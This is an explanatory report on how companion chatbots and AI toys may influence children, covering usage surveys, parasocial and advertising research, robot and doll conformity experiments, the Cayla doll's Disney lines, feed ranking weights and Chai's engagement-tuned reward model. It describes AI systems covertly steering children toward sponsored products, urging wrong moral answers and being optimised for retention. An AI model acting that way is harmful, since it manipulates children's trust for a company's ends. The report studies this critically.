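# How AI Companion Chatbots Influence Children Through Long-Running Conversation

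## What companion chatbots are, which children use them, and what counts as influence

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed or used to act as a friend, partner or character over repeated conversations. Users can type or speak to the same simulated personality for weeks or months. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. Many people also talk this way to ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose chatbot, meaning an assistant built for many tasks. Simpler companion apps existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but children began using such products widely only after that. In this report, a child is anyone under 18, and a teenager is anyone aged 13 to 17. "Minor" is the term used in laws and lawsuits.

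A company that runs a companion chatbot helps shape every sentence the chatbot says to a child. The evidence is patchy on whether this gives the company power over what the child believes, buys and does. Social media companies already have a related kind of power through feed ranking, which means ordering existing posts or videos by how strongly a user is predicted to react to each. A chatbot instead writes a new reply to whatever the child has just said.

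### How a chatbot keeps up a relationship

A companion chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of written language from large amounts of text, including books and websites. The model builds a reply by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. The Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, points out in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that chatbots write fluently without human understanding or experience, and that even their developers do not know in advance how they will answer a given message.

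On its own, the model has no fixed character and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The app supplies the character and the memory. The company, or on some apps a user, writes a persona, plain-language instructions that give the character a name, a history and a manner of speaking. Each time the child sends a message, the app typically sends the model the persona, some stored notes about the child, the recent conversation and the new message, and the model continues the conversation in character.

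The stored notes are the chatbot's memory. If a girl mentions in March that her dog is ill, the app can save that as a line of text. In April, the app includes the line in the text it sends to the model, and the character asks how the dog is doing, although nothing has been thinking about the dog in the meantime.

This arrangement matters for influence because the company controls the bundle. It can rewrite a persona overnight for everyone who talks to that character, or add an instruction that no user sees. It has less control over any single sentence because the model's output varies, but it can increase that control with a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies so that the company can favour the high-scoring ones.

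Many apps add a face and a voice. Samia Firmino, who spent a year researching more than 100 AI companions, describes their features in the UNICEF interview *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025). Users can choose a character's skin tone, hair style and temperament, and buy it virtual flowers, chocolates or cars. The character can join live audio calls, describe its emotions and send "selfies". It can also send a text or voice note first, so the child no longer starts every conversation. This is a small technical addition, since the app only needs a timer or another trigger to request an opening line from the model.

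Wording matters as much as any of these features. Relational style is chatbot wording that claims feelings, closeness or commitment, such as "I am here for you". It encourages anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. Children have long formed bonds with television characters who cannot return them, which psychologists call parasocial relationships. A companion chatbot cannot return the bond either, but it does reply to the child and ask about things in the child's life, such as the family dog.

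### Where children meet them

Dedicated companion apps are the clearest examples of companion chatbots. Character.AI let users aged 13 and over have open-ended chats until November 2025, when it withdrew the feature from under-18s. Many of its competitors are nominally for adults. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of children for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Six of the companion apps on the survey's list, including Replika and Chai, were rated 18+ in their terms of use, but 2% of the children had used an adults-only companion. This is not surprising if Firmino is right that most such apps check age with little more than a self-declared birthday, an email address or a guest login.

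General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not marketed as friends, but they reach far more children than companion chatbots do, and a child can go from doing homework to seeking company in the same app. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who uses chatbots to make practice questions, said he was so frightened of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

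Meta, Snapchat and TikTok have built chatbots into their social media apps, so the same company ranks a child's feed and runs the chatbot. These companies have years of practice in engagement optimisation, which means automatically adjusting a product to increase measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits.

AI toys put a similar system inside a stuffed animal or a doll, for children who may not yet be able to read. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, who named such a toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and put it to bed beside their other animals. Days later, one of them mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. Children have always talked to toys, but this one could respond to what a child said, draw on earlier conversations and give praise.

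JCOTS argues that the distinction between companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots used for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying model and from design features that both kinds share. The Australian survey partly supports this view. Half of the children who had used an assistant such as ChatGPT had used it for something personal, and similar shares of assistant users (20%) and companion users (23%) had discussed feelings or challenges in their lives. But Herbert and colleagues also found that 43% of companion users had used the app socially, to chat about interests, role-play or flirt, compared with 28% of assistant users. Assistant users were more likely to want advice (46% compared with 28%). The companion figures are based on fewer than 100 children, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain, but it is plausible that children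 use companions more to spend time and assistants more to get answers.

### How many children use them

Estimates of children's use range from about 3% to 72%, in large part because researchers asked different questions. The highest figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), written for Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. The lowest is for England and comes from *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026). Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, published the results of a single survey of US teenagers, conducted in autumn 2025, in two reports, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026).

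| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandle | Adolescents in England; published November 2026 | Turning to a chatbot for mental health support | Nearly 3% |
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 Australians aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | Ever using an app marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever using Character.ai | 9% |
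| McClain and colleagues | Same survey | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Same survey | Ever having a casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Using a companion for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 US teenagers, as above | Ever using any AI chatbot | 64% |
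| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers, as above | Ever using a companion, including ChatGPT or Claude used as one | 72% |

The 72% figure depends on a broad definition. Robb and Mann told respondents that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters" that feel personal to talk to, gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. They said the survey was not about homework helpers. Still, when they asked how teenagers used or viewed these companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program" and only 33% chose any social purpose. A teenager who had once asked ChatGPT how its day was going could truthfully have answered yes to the main question. In the same survey, 52% used companions regularly, meaning at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily.

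According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), the sample also combined 719 teenagers from a panel recruited by random sampling with 341 from a panel that was not. This mix may have changed the figure somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 72% and 8%.

Herbert and colleagues reached 8% with the opposite method. They showed children a list of named apps and did the sorting themselves, based on how each app was marketed. A child who confides in ChatGPT every night therefore counts as an assistant user. Counting children who used assistants for personal reasons gives about 39% of all those surveyed, since 78% had used an assistant and half of those had used one for personal reasons. That may be too broad, because "personal" included advice about physical health. Counting only social uses gives about 22%.

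Only 10% of the Australian teenagers used companions, so age explains little of the gap with the American figure. That 10% is close to the 9% of US teenagers who told Pew they had used Character.ai. In both countries, then, around one teenager in ten reports using companion apps when researchers ask about them by name.

Surveys agree more closely on specific uses of chatbots than on their headline figures. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support. Pew's survey, conducted within a few months of theirs, found that 12% got emotional support or advice from any chatbot. Later figures are higher, but the questions were also broader. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with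 it, or about a third of all the children. The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students. In its announcement, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), it reported that more than half use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, while NPR reported nearly two-thirds for a category that also included use as a companion. Some of the rise since 2025 is probably real, but nobody can say how much because the wording changed each time.

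Some groups of children are more likely than others to use companion apps. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7% of children without a disability. So had 27% of teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise not heterosexual, compared with 8% of straight teenagers, though the first group numbered only 96. In the United States, Faverio and Sidoti found that Character.ai use was twice as common in households earning under $75,000 a year as in richer ones (14% and 7%). Only 43% of Australian parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of those whose child had used an assistant.

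Some children also start using chatbots well before the official minimum age of 13. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 36% of American nine-year-olds had used either, based on a survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. The figure again combines companions with other chatbots. None of these surveys includes the five- and six-year-olds who play with AI toys.

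### What counts as influence

People easily confuse several different claims about a chatbot's power over a child. In an invented case, Mia, who is 13, has talked to a character called Juno most nights for two months, and she cried on the evening the app stopped working. One night she asks Juno whether her skin is bad enough to need a special cleanser, and she takes the answer as she would an older cousin's. Juno recommends a brand that has paid the app's owner to have Juno bring it up, and on Saturday Mia spends her pocket money on it.

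There are four claims in that story, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that **Mia is attached to Juno**, researchers would want to see her seek the character out and miss it when it is gone, ideally with measurements repeated over weeks. Emotional dependence is a stronger condition. It means relying on the chatbot for comfort so much that doing without it is distressing or it displaces other support. The survey evidence is limited and mixed. Common Sense Media found that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of daily users, would find a month without AI hard, but "AI" there included homework tools. Among those who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, a quarter sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. But 80% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent less. The Youth AI Safety Institute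 found that just 11% of teenage AI users enjoyed it "a lot". If some children are strongly attached, they are probably a minority that averages hide.

**Mia trusts what Juno tells her.** Trust has to be measured separately from attachment, because a child can adore a character but think its advice is silly, or believe everything ChatGPT says about chemistry but feel nothing for it. Robb and Mann found that 23% of teenagers trusted information or advice from AI companions "quite a bit" or "completely", 27% "somewhat", and 50% a little or not at all. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were more likely to choose one of the top two answers (27%) than those aged 15 to 17 (20%). These percentages include the 28% of teenagers who had never used a companion, so they do not show how much users trust the chatbot they talk to.

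How much children say they trust a chatbot is also a weak guide to what they do with a particular answer. A better test would give them a wrong answer from a chatbot and see who accepts it, or have the chatbot contradict a parent or teacher and see whom they believe. Many would be at a disadvantage, because only 35% of the children in the 2026 Common Sense survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. But only 5% would go to a chatbot first to discuss feelings or personal problems.

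**Juno changed what Mia believed or did.** Mia bought the cleanser after Juno recommended it, but she might have bought it anyway after seeing it in a video or a friend's bathroom. To show that the conversation had an effect, researchers would need to compare children who had it with similar children who didn't, preferably assigning them to the two groups at random. Surveys can't provide that comparison, but they can record what children believe happened. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion, which would be a welcome influence. In Australia, 13% of children who had used an assistant or companion said it had tried to control them in some way.

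Sometimes the link between what a chatbot says and what a child does is clear without a trial. Shah and Murphy-Reuter write that when Gremmy's battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house. This example involves one child and one small errand, so it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can alter a teenager's opinions or spending.

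**Juno did it for someone else.** In sponsored steering, a chatbot uses its replies to move a user towards a product someone has paid to promote. The outside party could also be a government or a political campaign, and it could give orders instead of money. Proving this requires evidence of the payment or order and evidence that the replies changed because of it. Without any sponsor, a chatbot might recommend the same cleanser because the brand is common in its training text. Mia would struggle to tell the difference. Her persuasion knowledge, the ability to recognise that someone is trying to persuade her and to respond accordingly, may serve her well enough with a television advert. But Juno's instruction would be in the part of the bundle that she never sees, so asking children about it in a survey would reveal very little. The evidence has to come from the companies' contracts and systems,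 or from experiments in which researchers play the sponsor.

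## Media characters, talking dolls and robots: what was known about children's trust before 2022

Long before children could talk to a large language model, psychologists had studied how children bond with television characters, and advertising researchers had studied when children recognize that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. Roboticists had also run a few small experiments testing whether a robot could change a child's answer. Almost none of this work involved a machine that could hold an open-ended conversation, but most expectations about companion chatbots come from it.

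### Bonds with characters who cannot reply

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of the parasocial relationship in 1956 to describe how audiences relate to radio and television performers. Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction, the sense of being in a conversation during a single programme, from the parasocial relationship that builds up over many programmes.

Very young children form these bonds too. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a research review, describes a survey in which Bond and Calvert asked parents of children aged six months to eight years about their children's favourite characters. The bond had three parts: the child found the character comforting, treated it as a person and believed it could exist in real life. Parents' encouragement, toys of the character and repeated viewing helped the bond grow.

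Calvert and colleagues later built a version of Dora the Explorer that could reply to children aged four to six as they played a maths game with her. A hidden researcher supplied the replies. Children who were more familiar with Dora answered her questions faster, and they talked more about maths when her replies fitted what they had just said. But they solved the problems just as quickly with a responsive voice and no character. For this narrow task, a relevant reply seems to have mattered at least as much as who gave it.

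By 2020, 41% of homes in a Common Sense Media survey had a smart speaker, so many children already lived with a talking machine. In a study of children aged 6 to 10 by Girouard-Hallam and colleagues, 93% said a voice assistant they knew was smart and 65% said it could be a friend, but 83% thought it was fine to sell it. Children evidently use the word "friend" for something they do not regard as a person, so their answers to survey questions about friendship with chatbots are hard to interpret.

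### The age at which children see through an advert

In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people gradually build up "persuasion knowledge", and that noticing an attempt at persuasion can change the meaning of what they are watching. For example, a girl who learns that a butter company paid for a baking video may start to see it as an advertisement.

Children acquire this knowledge in steps. Most can tell a television advert from a programme by about the age of five. By eight, they generally understand that an advertiser wants to sell them something, but they take longer to grasp that the advertiser also wants to change what they think and feel. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) describes children aged 8 to 12 as "cued processors", who have the knowledge but need a prompt to use it. Adverts inside other content are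 harder to spot. In interview studies cited in the paper, children aged 9 to 12 and even teenagers up to 16 had trouble recognising hidden advertising in YouTube videos.

There is no clear age at which children become able to resist advertising. Most studies have found no link between how well children understand advertising and how much they like the advertised brand. In one line of research on influencers who promoted unhealthy food, children who saw an advertising disclosure ate more of the product.

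Age still matters well into the teens, though. In *The effects of interactive brand placements in online games*, Van Reijmersdal, Jansz and colleagues (2010) describe an experiment with 2,453 girls aged 11 to 17. Encountering a brand inside a game improved girls' image of it and their intentions towards it. Among girls who had never used the brand, the placement influenced the youngest more than the oldest.

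### A sponsored video by someone children like

Boerman and van Reijmersdal tested whether it helps children to be told that someone was paid to promote a product, and whether it still helps when they are fond of that person. They showed 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 a shortened version of a real video by Enzo Knol, a YouTuber with more than two million followers. Knol announces that he wants to eat more healthily, then cooks fish fingers with his girlfriend. The pair repeatedly call them healthy, and he names the brand three times.

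About half the children, chosen at random, first saw a ten-second notice in large white letters on a black screen, explaining that the brand was paying Knol to advertise in his vlog. Only 48% of these children could later report its content, so the researchers analysed them separately from those who could not.

| Measure | No disclosure | Saw it, did not recall it | Recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
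| Recognised advertising (1–6) | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13 |
| Understood it was meant to sell (1–6) | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
| Understood it was meant to persuade (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| Remembered the brand | 56% | 67% | 93% |
| Liked the brand (1–6) | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted the fish fingers for dinner (1–6) | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |

Children who took in the disclosure understood the video's purpose much better, but on average they liked the brand just as much and wanted the product about as much as the other children. They also remembered the brand better, probably in part because the disclosure named it.

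The disclosure had a weaker effect against the advertiser that the averages do not show. Children who understood that the video was meant to sell tended to want the fish fingers less. They also tended to like the brand less, though apparently not if they had a strong bond with Knol. The researchers measured this bond by asking, for example, whether the child wanted to be like him or would be sorry if he stopped making videos. By helping children understand that the video was meant to sell, the disclosure lowered liking for the brand by about one point among those with a weak bond, 0.63 points among those with a moderate bond and a negligible 0.06 points among those with a strong one.

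This finding about fans is fragile, because the statistical margin was narrow and the bond did not affect whether understanding reduced children's desire for the product. Children who remember a disclosure may also differ from those who don't, although a weaker pattern remained when the researchers ignored recall. Most of the sample hardly ever watched Knol, and a "strong" bond meant an average answer of about "yes, maybe". Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the sponsored labels some chatbots now attach to shopping suggestions would help the most attached children much.

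### Robots and a doll that gave wrong answers

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether children would follow a machine even when they could see it was wrong. They used a method that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s, in which a participant says which of three lines is the same length as another line. The answer is obvious, but several people secretly working with the experimenter speak first, and on two-thirds of the rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group on 32% of those rounds.

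In the new version, three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall, sat at the table and answered first. The experimenter called them Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with them as if they were participants. They gave wrong answers in 12 of the 18 rounds.

Sixty adults took the test alone, with three people or with the robots. They often followed the people's answers but did no worse with the robots than alone. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, took it either alone or with the robots at their school in Plymouth. They scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth. When the robots and a child were both wrong, the child gave the robots' answer 74% of the time, whereas random guessing between the two wrong lines would have matched it about half the time. The children did no worse on the rounds in which the robots were right, so the robots had not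 simply distracted them.

The drop amounts to about one answer in eight, so the children mostly relied on what they saw. The researchers did not test children alongside other children, so the experiment cannot show whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. It is also unclear why adults and children differed. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that the children may have seen such small robots as on their own level.

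The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into the room. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that a robot usually has an owner, whose influence it may carry. So even if the children were deferring to the adult, the finding is still a reason for concern about companion chatbots, whose owners can rewrite their instructions at any time.

Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, tested judgments of right and wrong rather than line lengths. The doll was My Friend Cayla, which was then on sale, but a researcher controlled what it said. Forty children aged 4 to 10 watched five short videos and judged whether each act was OK. Two acts were moral wrongs (teasing and hitting another child) and three broke ordinary rules, such as standing up during story time. Some children then played noughts and crosses with the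 doll, and others played with an adult. When they answered the questions again, their partner first said that every act was OK. A control group answered twice with no partner.

The adult shifted children's answers about ordinary rules but had no clear effect on their answers about teasing and hitting. Children in the doll group were more likely than the control group to switch to saying that these moral wrongs were OK, but their answers about ordinary rules did not differ significantly from the control group's.

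This result is odd and may be a fluke. Only 12 children had the doll as a partner, each answered two moral questions, and the finding would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the researchers' six comparisons. Some children may also have been playing with Cayla rather than agreeing with it. One child, whom the researchers call Jamie, stared at the doll when it approved of teasing and answered "Not OK". When it approved of the next act, Jamie looked at it again, then went along with it three times in a row.

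The doll failed to get children to do something forbidden. A researcher gave 31 of the children a box containing a treat, asked them not to look inside and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult urged the child to open it. Six of the 12 children with the adult gave in. Those with the doll held out for an average of 4 minutes 58 seconds, slightly longer than children whom nobody urged to open the box. One boy moved the box out of the way and said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty." The five-year-old who searched the house for Gremmy's charger was more willing to help, but no adult had told him not to look for it.

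The children's statements about the doll did not predict how they behaved with it. A boy called Avery rejected every one of Cayla's answers and often scolded the doll, then told the researchers that it always told the truth. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) warns that AI toys exploit young children's trust, and cites research in which 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth. Avery's case is a reason to be cautious about such surveys, because many of those children might still ignore Alexa if it told them to open the box.

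### Two months with the same robot

Williams and colleagues expected the doll's influence to grow as children spent more time with it, but each child met it only once. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) reported on 17 children aged four to six, at two preschools in the Boston area, who played with a furry robot named Green in eight sessions over two months. Green told a story about a scene on a tablet, then invited the child to tell one. A hidden operator chose Green's responses from a script. The stories included 24 words that the researchers hoped to teach.

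Almost all the children said that the robot, Green, was their friend. On average they knew 13.4 of the tested words beforehand and 18.9 afterwards, but there was no comparison group without a robot, and the first test may have taught them a few of the words. The children also copied Green without being asked. After Green told a story about a boy called Micah who played ball, one child told another in which Micah went on the swings and made a new friend. Several children retold Green's own stories.

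To measure rapport, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal compared how the child and the robot, Green, used small words such as "the" and "but". Adults who get on well tend to use these words in similar ways. Children whose use of them was closer to Green's also borrowed more of its phrases, with correlations of 0.67 in the first half of the study and 0.73 in the second. They did not do significantly better on the vocabulary test.

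So children who showed more rapport with the robot also imitated it more, but they did not demonstrably learn more. Even the link with imitation is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because the rapport and imitation measures both count ways the child's language resembled the robot's. A direct measure of affection might have produced a different result. Rapport scores also hardly changed between the first four sessions and the last four, so they provide no evidence that the relationship deepened over time.

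Adapting the robot to the child may have mattered more. From the fifth session, Green told 12 of the children stories that suited their language ability. These children learned an average of 6.9 new words, compared with 2.5 for the five whose stories did not match their level. They also kept borrowing Green's phrases, while the other five borrowed fewer. This is at most weak evidence, because one group had only five children.

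Designers can also try to create rapport. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) tested two techniques with 86 children aged three to eight. In one, the robot adjusted its speech to match the child's. In the other, it told the child that it had trouble hearing and speaking. The researchers report that these techniques made children more accepting of the robot, happier with it and more likely to copy its language. Companion apps use similar techniques when a character picks up a user's way of talking or shares a sad story about its past.

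### My Friend Cayla and the Disney lines

The Cayla doll that families bought in shops replied automatically, without a researcher controlling it. Its microphone and speaker were linked to a phone app, which sent the child's speech to a company called Nuance for recognition. The app answered factual questions using Wikipedia or a weather site, and responded to small talk with prepared lines. The doll was aimed at children aged four and over and sold for about $70 in Norway.

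Some of the prepared lines praised Disney. In *#Toyfail* (2016), the Norwegian Consumer Council gave the example of Cayla talking about how much she loved *The Little Mermaid*. It also reported that ToyQuest, the company behind the app, had licensing agreements with Disney and the children's channel Nickelodeon. On 6 December, the Council sent two Norwegian regulators its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016) and attached the doll's answers, which a consultancy had extracted from the app. The Council argued that the answers could look like product placement for the company's partners, and asked whether they broke the rules on marketing to children.

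The same month, four American groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Digital Democracy, Consumers Union and the Campaign for a Commercial Free Childhood (now Fairplay). Fortune (2016) reported that they had counted dozens of phrases about Disney films and theme parks in the doll's speech. Cayla said that her favourite song was "Let It Go" from *Frozen* and that she wanted to visit Epcot. The groups considered this deceptive because the doll's maker, Genesis Toys, did not tell families that these phrases were advertising.

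Neither complaint showed that Disney had paid for the lines or asked for them. According to Education Week (2016), it was unclear whether Genesis and Disney had any agreement, and the American groups wanted the FTC to find out. ToyQuest's licensing deals show a business relationship, but a scriptwriter might have given the doll these tastes because many young girls share them. One mother told Education Week that she and her daughter had talked to Cayla about Disney, but that the doll had not brought it up. The case is good evidence that a company can script a toy friend to praise a brand, but nobody appears to have measured whether children who owned a Cayla wanted more Disney products.

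A company can also promote its own products this way, without a sponsor. The Council noted that Hello Barbie, a talking doll from Mattel, chatted about friends and pets that Mattel sold separately.

Privacy soon dominated the response to Cayla. The Council's tests had found that anyone with a phone within about 15 metres could connect to the doll, listen through it and speak to the child. EPIC (2017) reported that by January 2017 Walmart and Toys "R" Us had stopped selling the toys and the FTC had promised to "carefully review" the complaint. That July, the advertising industry's own children's unit referred Genesis to the FTC for failing to properly answer its questions about privacy (BBB National Programs, *CARU Refers Genesis Toys, Maker of Cayla ‘Connected’ Doll, to FTC*, 2017).

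### From prepared lines to improvised replies

The experiment limited Cayla's power to persuade, since the doll gave its opinion only once per question and never argued when a child disagreed. A chatbot could answer the boy who called the doll naughty with a reason, then a better one, and could raise the matter again the next day using a saved note of what he had said. This would plausibly persuade more children than Cayla did, but it might also annoy them, and no experiment from this period tested it.

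The question a child asks probably matters as much as the machine. Asch's test has an obvious right answer, so people who give the wrong one are mostly trying to fit in. Three robots that agree with each other can create that kind of pressure, but a single chatbot on a phone mostly cannot. When Mia asks Juno whether her skin is bad enough to need a special cleanser, however, she has no obvious right answer to check Juno's against. Psychologists use the term "informational influence" for the effect others have on people who rely on them because they are unsure. These experiments provide little evidence of how much informational influence a machine has over a child.

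These studies provide even less evidence about teenagers, since the children in the robot and doll experiments were ten or younger. Vollmer and colleagues found that pressure from robots influenced children aged seven to nine but not adults. Susceptibility to this pressure may fade between those ages, but they tested nobody aged 10 to 17. Fondness for a character could change differently with age, since teenagers also form parasocial relationships with influencers.

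Improvised replies also make hidden promotion harder to prove. Investigators could extract Cayla's answers from the app, read them and hand them to a regulator. A chatbot has no fixed list of answers, so testers have to ask it the same things many times in different ways to find out whether it favours Disney, or whether an AI toy repeats a government's position. The company can change the instructions before the testers have finished.

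## How feeds and companion chatbots are tuned to hold attention, 2021 to 2025

Cayla's scriptwriters decided in advance what the doll would say about Disney. Social media companies cannot pick each child's next video by hand, and companion app companies cannot script every sentence, so they choose a measure, such as minutes watched or messages sent, and use software to select whatever it predicts will increase that measure. Feeds worked this way for years before chatbots did, and outsiders know more about feeds.

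### How a feed chooses the next post

Most large platforms share a basic design, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). When a child opens the app, roughly the following happens:

1. The app gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the child follows and others from strangers.
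2. For each post, a model predicts how likely this child is to react in various ways, such as liking it, replying, watching to the end or blocking the author. It learned to do this from records of what users did before.
3. The app multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by score, makes some adjustments and shows the child the top ones.
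5. It records what the child does, which changes the next round of predictions.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight for that reaction. Some platforms also include predicted amounts, such as seconds of viewing.

In 2023, Twitter published the weights its feed algorithm gave to different kinds of engagement. Narayanan called this a first for a major platform in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). According to Social Media Today, a reply counted for 13.5, and a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with counted for 75. The company, now called X, released a newer version of the code in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentator's reading of that code, reports that the system gathers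 a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each and shows 35. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

The last number affects the score less than its size suggests, because it is multiplied by a very small probability. A predicted 10% chance that a user will like a post adds 0.05 to the score. A predicted 1-in-5,000 chance that the same user will report it subtracts about 0.047, nearly offsetting that gain.

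A company builds its priorities into a feed through the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement. X quadruples the weight on replies when an original post comes from someone who follows the user back, so the feed favours posts from friends the user is likely to answer. According to Narayanan, Facebook combined likes, reactions, comments and reshares, while YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected the user to watch. TikTok appeared to combine likes, comments and playing time, with a strong preference for videos that people finish.

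These companies ultimately want advertising revenue and users who come back next month, but nobody can tell which individual posts contribute to that. Companies can measure likes and skipped videos within seconds, so they use engagement as a stand-in, sometimes a poor one. For example, before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread, and YouTube switched to watch time.

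### What people react to and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how well engagement matches what users would choose if they stopped to think. They surveyed 806 adult Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

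Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets overall, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The ranked political tweets also expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking increased use while giving people hardly more of what they said they wanted.

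Ranking posts by what people say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by participants' stated preferences, the feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

The study covers only adults, at one point in time, and more than half of them were under 35. It also provides little evidence about lasting influence. The researchers cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking on how people felt about their political opponents. A feed can apparently hold someone's attention for months without changing that attitude.

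### Chai's experiment with millions of conversations

Chai Research launched its companion app, Chai, in 2021. Two years later, its staff and collaborators described how they had tuned chatbots to hold attention, much as feeds are tuned, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023). They started from GPT-J, a language model that was small even then, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

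The researchers then needed examples of engaging replies. Paying people to judge millions of them would have been slow and expensive, so they used records of how Chai's users had behaved. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting after it, and the last reply or two before the user left counted as failures. In another, a reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one. The researchers also tried the star ratings that the app occasionally requested, but these helped much less, perhaps because 84% of them were the maximum four stars. None of these methods required anyone to judge whether a reply was true, kind or good for the user.

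With up to 24 million such examples, they trained a reward model to estimate

R(reply) = the probability that the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far.

Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. The reward model scored them and the app sent the one with the highest score. Choosing from sixteen replies made conversations about 14% longer than choosing from four, but every extra reply takes computing power, so the researchers generally stayed with four.

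The researchers randomly assigned new users to different versions of the chatbot and followed them for 30 days. Retention here means the share of users active on day 30. The percentages compare each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
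| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the retention rate itself. If 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would have raised that to 13.

Most surprisingly, the middle row shows that avoiding replies users rejected barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much as keeping users talking did. Some of this gain may be harmless, since people may return to a chatbot because it makes fewer mistakes. The result also suggests that tuning for long conversations and tuning for retention could produce rather different chatbots.

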